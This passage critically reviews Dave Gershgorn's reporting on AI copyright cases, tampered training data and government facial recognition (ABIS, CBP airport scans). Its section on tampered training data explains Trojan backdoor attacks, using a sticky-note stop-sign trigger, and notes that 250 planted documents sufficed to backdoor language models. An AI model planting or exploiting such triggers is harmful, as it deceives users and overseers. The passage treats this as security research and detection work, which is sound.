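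At one point the article conflates the two issues, suggesting that a ruling in favour of training would remove the need to cite programmers' licences. Such a ruling would cover the copies made during training, but a long passage of Celis's code in someone else's program could still infringe. Plagiarism Today's *GitHub, Copilot and the Copyright Around AI* separates the issues and adds a responsible party that Gershgorn left out, the programmer who accepts Copilot's suggestion. It goes too far in claiming that GitHub would escape liability altogether, since a copyright owner can also sue the supplier.

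Gershgorn is wrong that the Supreme Court upheld Google's fair-use claim in the Google Books case. A federal judge in New York ruled for Google in November 2013, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016. Declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision. The Second Circuit's ruling therefore binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and judges in California, where many AI companies are based, are free to disagree.

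Courts began to rule on AI training itself in 2025:

- In February, a judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used legal summaries from Thomson Reuters to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed.
- In June, Judge William Alsup in California found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.
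- Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. Chhabria added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

These decisions support Lemley and Casey's view of training more than they oppose it. The plaintiffs in Alsup's case had not claimed that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their books, so the decision does not settle the output question. By the end of 2025, no federal appeals court had decided whether AI training is fair use.

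Programmers sued over Copilot in November 2022, relying mainly on their licences and on a law against removing copyright information rather than claiming ordinary copyright infringement. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim about copyright information because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but let a claim about the licences continue. The court could settle the issue of credit that Celis raised without deciding whether the training was fair use.

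### Tampered training data and AI safety

Training data can also give an attacker control over a system. In December 2018, Gershgorn's Quartz article *US spies want to know how to identify compromised AI* covered a request for ideas from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He worked from public procurement documents and interviewed nobody. Nextgov, a trade publication, reported the same news in *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018).

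His example is software that reads road signs. An attacker adds pictures of stop signs with sticky notes on them to the software's training examples of speed-limit signs, so it learns that a sticky note means "speed limit". It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so normal tests don't reveal the problem. If the attacker later puts a sticky note on a real stop sign, a self-driving car may fail to stop. Security researchers call this a Trojan attack.

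Gershgorn correctly distinguished tampering with training data from an adversarial example, in which someone alters an object to fool software that nobody has tampered with. The article's main picture blurs the difference by showing a turtle that a computer mistook for a rifle, a famous adversarial example that didn't involve tampered data.

According to the article, IARPA's programme was expected to end within two years, but it lasted longer. Researchers developed two main ways to find a Trojan: inspecting a network's internal values for signs of tampering, and searching for a small pattern that reliably changed the network's answers. Some untampered networks also had such patterns, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. The threat has also spread to language models, which learn from text that anyone can put on the web. In October 2025 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported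 that 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple Trojan in every size of model they tested.

This is the closest Gershgorn's documented work for Quartz comes to AI safety as a technical field. He also covered OpenAI, which was founded to develop advanced AI safely, but he wrote about access to its technology. In 2020 he reported for OneZero that the company was not sharing the code for its language model GPT-3 with researchers.

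None of Gershgorn's headlines in the archives of Nextgov, Government Executive and Route Fifty concerns superintelligence or human extinction. The archives hold only a selection of his work, so he may have written about these subjects elsewhere, and the absence of such headlines is no basis for attributing a view to him.

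## Reporting on facial recognition and government surveillance

Gershgorn wrote about facial recognition, software that compares a face image with stored images to confirm or find a person's identity, throughout his coverage of government from 2018 to 2021. For these stories he relied mostly on public records, such as contracts, audits, annual reports and documents that agencies released under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies write such records for budget officials and auditors, so they often include facts that a press release would leave out, though they seldom show how well a system works.

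### Confirming an identity and searching for one

Facial recognition software turns a photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and calculates how similar it is to other templates. The Government Accountability Office's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) distinguishes two uses. Verification compares a face with one stored photograph to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as when a person unlocks a phone with their face. Identification compares an unknown face with photographs of many people and returns possible matches.

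Either use can produce a false positive, which matches two different people, or a false negative, which fails to match two pictures of the same person. At a passport desk, a false negative delays an honest traveller until an officer looks at the passport, while a false positive lets an impostor through. In a police search, a false positive can make someone a suspect without their knowing that the search took place. In 2023, Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in jail in Detroit for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. The podcast Technically Optimistic reports that, according to her lawsuit, facial recognition software had mistakenly matched her.

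Searching a bigger database also produces more false positives. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. A check against one passport photograph would almost never produce a false match, but a search of seven million faces would return seven wrong people on average.

Investigators are therefore supposed to treat the results as leads. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) seems to go further with Mobile Fortify, an app its officers use to scan people's faces. An ICE official said officers had used the app more than 200,000 times, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. The reporter Joseph Cox said in On the Media's *Trump's Plan to Tank America* that ICE considers a result definitive proof of immigration status, even when a birth certificate contradicts it.

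### Streetlights and the White House

In November 2018, Gershgorn and Justin Rohrlich reported for Quartz that ICE and the Drug Enforcement Administration were hiding surveillance cameras in streetlights. They had found the purchases in federal contract records, which showed that the agencies had spent about $50,000 in all with a small company in Houston. The records did not show where the cameras were. Government Executive ran the story with the line "things are always being watched", a quote from the company's owner.

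The story is only indirectly about AI, since a hidden camera just records. Facial recognition would let an agency search the recordings for a particular person. Soon afterwards, Gershgorn reported for Quartz that the Secret Service was testing something close to that at the White House. The software was meant to identify volunteers from the agency's staff among the people on camera, but the cameras also covered part of the street outside, so it scanned passers-by who had not volunteered. The Secret Service later abandoned the system.

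### The military's biometric database

Gershgorn's main investigation of surveillance appeared in OneZero in November 2019. It describes ABIS, the Defense Department's database of face, fingerprint, iris and DNA data. Blogs reprinted most of the article, with the opening in Prophecy Update's *Things To Come* (2019) and the rest in Nexus Decode's *How the U.S. Military’s Facial Recognition System Works* (2019).

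The main evidence is a set of slides and speaking notes by Glenn Krizay, then director of the Defense Forensics and Biometrics Agency, which oversaw ABIS. Krizay presented them in 2019 at the Identity Management Symposium, a defence conference closed to the public. OneZero obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act request and published them in full with the article. Gershgorn also used procurement records, which showed that the military spent more than $345 million on biometric databases in ten years.

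ABIS held data on 7.4 million people, most of it from military operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. The people in it included suspected terrorists, but also allied soldiers who had trained with US forces. A 2014 military manual advised that "almost every operation provides the opportunity to collect biometrics", and that enrolling as many people as possible would probably identify more persons of interest. Other documents listed voter registration, checks on job applicants and enlistment in partner countries' armies as possible sources of biometrics.

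The documents support the main point, that a person could end up in the database without being suspected of anything. But Gershgorn overstated the database's reach when he called it a dragnet of "anyone who has come in contact with the U.S. military abroad", because Afghanistan and Iraq alone had more than 70 million people, many of whom had dealt with American troops.

Units could add people of interest to the Biometrically Enabled Watch List, which produced an alert when a scan matched one of them. The military added more than 213,000 people to the list between 2008 and 2017, according to a GAO report that Gershgorn cited. Krizay's slides show 4,467 identifications from the list in the first half of 2019, including 2,728 of opposing forces in areas where US troops were operating. The article doesn't explain where the other 1,739 took place.

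It is also unclear whether the figure counts people or matches, since one person scanned at three checkpoints could produce three matches. Gershgorn used both words, and Hickey introduced the figure as 4,467 people in *Dave Gershgorn on the biometric dragnet*, an interview for the newsletter Numlock.

Krizay said of the purpose, "Denying our adversaries anonymity allows us to focus our lethality." The argument is that insurgents wear no uniforms and can give false names, so soldiers need another way to tell them from civilians. If the matches are right, the system could also spare people whom soldiers would otherwise detain or shoot by mistake. According to the GAO report, the military had arrested or killed more than 1,700 people after biometric or forensic matches. That total combines arrests with deaths, and face matches with matches from fingerprints and other traces, so it doesn't show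 how many people died because of a face match.

The published figures for the whole system also don't separate matches by face from matches by fingerprint or iris, although the story was billed as an explanation of how a "massive facial recognition system" works. A commenter on Slashdot's *This Is How the US Military's Massive Facial Recognition System Works* fairly complained that the story described what data the military collected but not how it analysed the data. The slides also don't give an error rate or any way for a person to get off the watch list.

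As evidence of the system's performance, Gershgorn reported that in 2009 the Defense Department's inspector general found it deeply flawed, with only five matches from 150 searches. The article doesn't establish how many of the 150 people were in the database, so the system may have missed many matches or found every one there was.

Gershgorn's most consequential conclusion was that the military could "readily search" biometric data on US citizens. According to Krizay's slides, ABIS was connected to the FBI's biometric database, which was connected in turn to those of state and local police. The documents establish these connections, but they don't show that the military was allowed to search the police databases, or how often it did so. Krizay's example was of a search in the other direction, in which data on a suspect in Detroit was compared against records that troops had collected on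 "some mountaintop in Asia".

Krizay's agency was also working on a link to the Department of Homeland Security's database, though some sharing had begun earlier. The Department of Defense's *IOT&E Report on the DOD Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) Version 1.2*, from the mid-2010s, mentions that badly formatted responses had disrupted sharing with Homeland Security and the United Kingdom. The testers found that the software matched records and sent watch-list alerts in time, but still judged that version "not operationally suitable".

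The Army withheld some of the other records OneZero requested, arguing that publishing them would amount to giving foreigners uncontrolled access. The danger to people whose biometrics US forces had collected became clearer in August 2021, when the Taliban took over Afghanistan and, The Intercept reported, captured handheld devices used to collect the data. Those people included Afghans who had provided their data to get jobs with the coalition.

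ABIS is still in use. The contractor Leidos won a $150 million contract for the system in 2016 and was still working on it in December 2022. That month, *PEO IEW&S biometrics and industry improve DOD ABIS, win Best Tech award* (Mitchell, 2022) described a faster way to transfer the system's very large files. The trade publication ID Tech reports that the Defense Department has since moved the database to the cloud and that the department's inspector general found significant security gaps. The Army has been looking for suppliers of new collection equipment.

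### The survey of federal agencies

Gershgorn's June 2021 article for The Verge covered the GAO report that defines the two kinds of search. The GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and found that 20 owned a facial recognition system or used someone else's. Gershgorn focused on the main finding, that the agencies failed to keep track of the outside systems they used.

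The headline was less accurate in attributing the outside systems to "private companies". GAO's category was "non-federal", which includes state and local governments as well as companies such as Clearview AI, whose software searches photographs collected from the internet. An FBI agent who asks a state agency to run a search is using a non-federal system. The difference matters for regulation because rules for private vendors would not cover searches by state police.

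The survey's numbers are also minimums. The auditors chose 42 of the 86 agencies on a government list of those with such officers and, before publishing, removed material that agencies considered sensitive. When they tested the questionnaire, some agencies warned that they could not guarantee their answers about outside systems because they kept no records and employees had to rely on memory, so the auditors asked about two years of use instead of five. The survey found that record-keeping was poor, which is also a reason to doubt its totals.

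GAO reported that six agencies had used facial recognition on pictures of the unrest and protests that followed George Floyd's death in May 2020, and three had used it on pictures of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. All of them told the auditors they had searched only for people suspected of crimes. GAO asked 13 agencies to start tracking the outside systems and assessing their risks. Twelve agreed to do both, and the Postal Service agreed to one and partly to the other.

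### No impostors at airports

In February 2021 Gershgorn reported for OneZero that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had scanned more than 23 million people in 2020 and caught no impostors at airports. An impostor here usually means someone travelling on another person's genuine passport. The story, which The Lowdown Blog (2021) reprinted, also gave totals since 2018 of seven impostors at airports and 285 at land crossings.

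*CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by Homeland Security's inspector general, explains how the check works. Before a flight arrives, the system gathers photographs of the listed passengers from passports, visas and earlier border crossings. It then compares each arriving traveller with this small gallery, which is technically a search, although the purpose is verification. If it finds no match, an officer scans the passport and the software compares the traveller with the photograph on its chip. If that also fails, the traveller goes to a second inspection.

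CBP published a running total that had not changed, rather than announcing a zero for the year. John Wagner, a senior CBP official, had told Congress in Wagner (2020), *About Face*, that the count at airports was seven as of 7 January 2020. It was still seven in the annual report that Gershgorn used. Techdirt's *CBP Facial Recognition Program Has Gathered 50 Million Face Photos* quotes the passage from that report.

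That report covered the fiscal year from October 2019 to September 2020, as Gizmodo's *CBP Facial Recognition Scanners Failed to Find a Single Imposter At Airports* points out, so "in 2020" is misleading. The inspector general's audit lists every impostor caught at an airport from May 2019 to September 2021. The first was caught in Atlanta on 26 September 2020 and eight more by the end of December, so the correct count is one for the fiscal year and nine for the calendar year. Gershgorn could not have known this from CBP's figures, which omitted the Atlanta case.

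The 23 million is also the wrong number to compare with the zero, because it includes people at seaports and pedestrian crossings and people leaving the country, while the impostors were all trying to enter.

Even a correct zero would say little by itself. If *n* impostors try to get through and the system catches each with probability *p*, the chance that it catches none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Some invented cases show how different the explanations can be:

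| Impostors who try | Chance of catching each | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.003% |

If many impostors had come and the system were good at catching them, it would probably have caught at least one. Catching none is about as consistent with a good system and no impostors as with a nearly useless system that missed a hundred. Techdirt gave both explanations and thought that neither justified the programme. A reader suggested a third, that the cameras had scared impostors away. Deterrence would reduce the number of impostors, but so would the drop in travel during the pandemic. Travel through airports fell by 54% that fiscal year.

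CBP usually cites its match rate of more than 97% as evidence of accuracy, but that rate doesn't show how often the system catches impostors. Wagner defined it as the share of travellers with a usable photograph whom the system matched to a picture in the gallery, so it measures how smoothly honest people get through. Software that matched every face to some passenger on the list would score 100% even though it caught no impostors.

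Measuring *p* requires sending a known number of impostors through, much as the Secret Service used volunteers at the White House. CBP did this with undercover testers between November 2018 and August 2019, and DHS OIG reported that CBP officers did not always identify them. The agency told officers to send every traveller aged 14 or over with an unresolved mismatch to a second inspection, and later changed the software so that officers could not override these mismatches.

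CBP's later figures are the best evidence about why it had caught no impostors at airports. It caught none in the 16 months or so before 26 September 2020, then 39 in the following 12 months. At pedestrian crossings, the running total rose from 285 to 916 by the end of fiscal 2021, according to Biometric Update (2022). Stricter procedures, more cameras and recovering travel could all have contributed, but it is hard to believe that there had been no airport impostors before. The earlier zero was probably due partly to weak detection, as Gershgorn's story implied. The later figures also show that the system could catch people, which his story gave readers little reason to expect.

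To catch the 39 impostors, officers sent about 23,000 travellers to a second inspection because of a mismatch between May 2019 and September 2021, or about 590 for every impostor found. That is still only one in 2,200 of the 51.1 million people scanned. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a much more alarming estimate, calculating that a 3% error rate would mean more than a million misidentifications a year at New York's Kennedy airport (POGO, 2020). But a failure to match in the gallery usually leads to a passport scan, so most of those travellers would lose a few seconds. CBP also let 15 of the 39 impostors into the country as US citizens, so some people with the wrong passport did have a right to enter.

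Gershgorn was sceptical of CBP's claim that its system worked equally well for all demographic groups, and noted that the agency had released no data to support it. CBP had indeed released no such data from its own operations, but Gershgorn could have added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, had tested an algorithm from CBP's supplier, NEC, and ranked it among the best. Wagner had cited those results to Congress a year earlier and promised to give the laboratory CBP's data for an independent analysis.

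CBP first cites the law in defending the system. In 1996 Congress ordered a system to record foreigners' arrivals and departures, and it added a biometric requirement after the attacks of September 2001. Wagner argued that passports had become so hard to forge that people now borrowed real ones, and that American passports were the most prized because citizens don't give fingerprints at the border. CBP also expected faster queues and, in the report Gershgorn used, said the technology would help restore travellers' confidence during the pandemic. The previous November, Gershgorn had written for OneZero about employers tracking their workers during the pandemic.

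The programme has grown much larger since then. CBP has required photographs of all non-citizens who enter or leave the country since 26 December 2025, while citizens can still opt out, according to Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a ‘bedrock’ of traveler identification, CBP official says* (2026). CBP's new rule, *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), credits the system with detecting more than 2,000 impostors since 2018. Identity Week's *CBP doubles down on seamless global entry* (2025) gives 22,000, but the rule is the better source because it is the agency's formal document. Identity Week also reports that the system has processed 803 million travellers. Using the rule's figure, that would mean roughly one impostor for every 400,000 travellers.

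Besides catching impostors, the programme is justified as a way to find people who have overstayed their visas. According to the rule, cameras at departure gates have helped identify more than 444,000 of them. CBP expects the programme to cost $860 million more than it saves between 2017 and 2029, and could not put a value on the added security.

Wagner told Congress that this was "not a surveillance program", because CBP does not hide its cameras and travellers know that it is photographing them. The agency deletes citizens' pictures within 12 hours, but it sends foreign travellers' pictures to Homeland Security's biometric database, which can keep them for up to 75 years. Wagner said this was for "future law enforcement purposes". A photograph used to confirm a visitor's passport can therefore match decades later in a search to identify an unknown person. Krizay's agency was working to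 connect the same database to ABIS.
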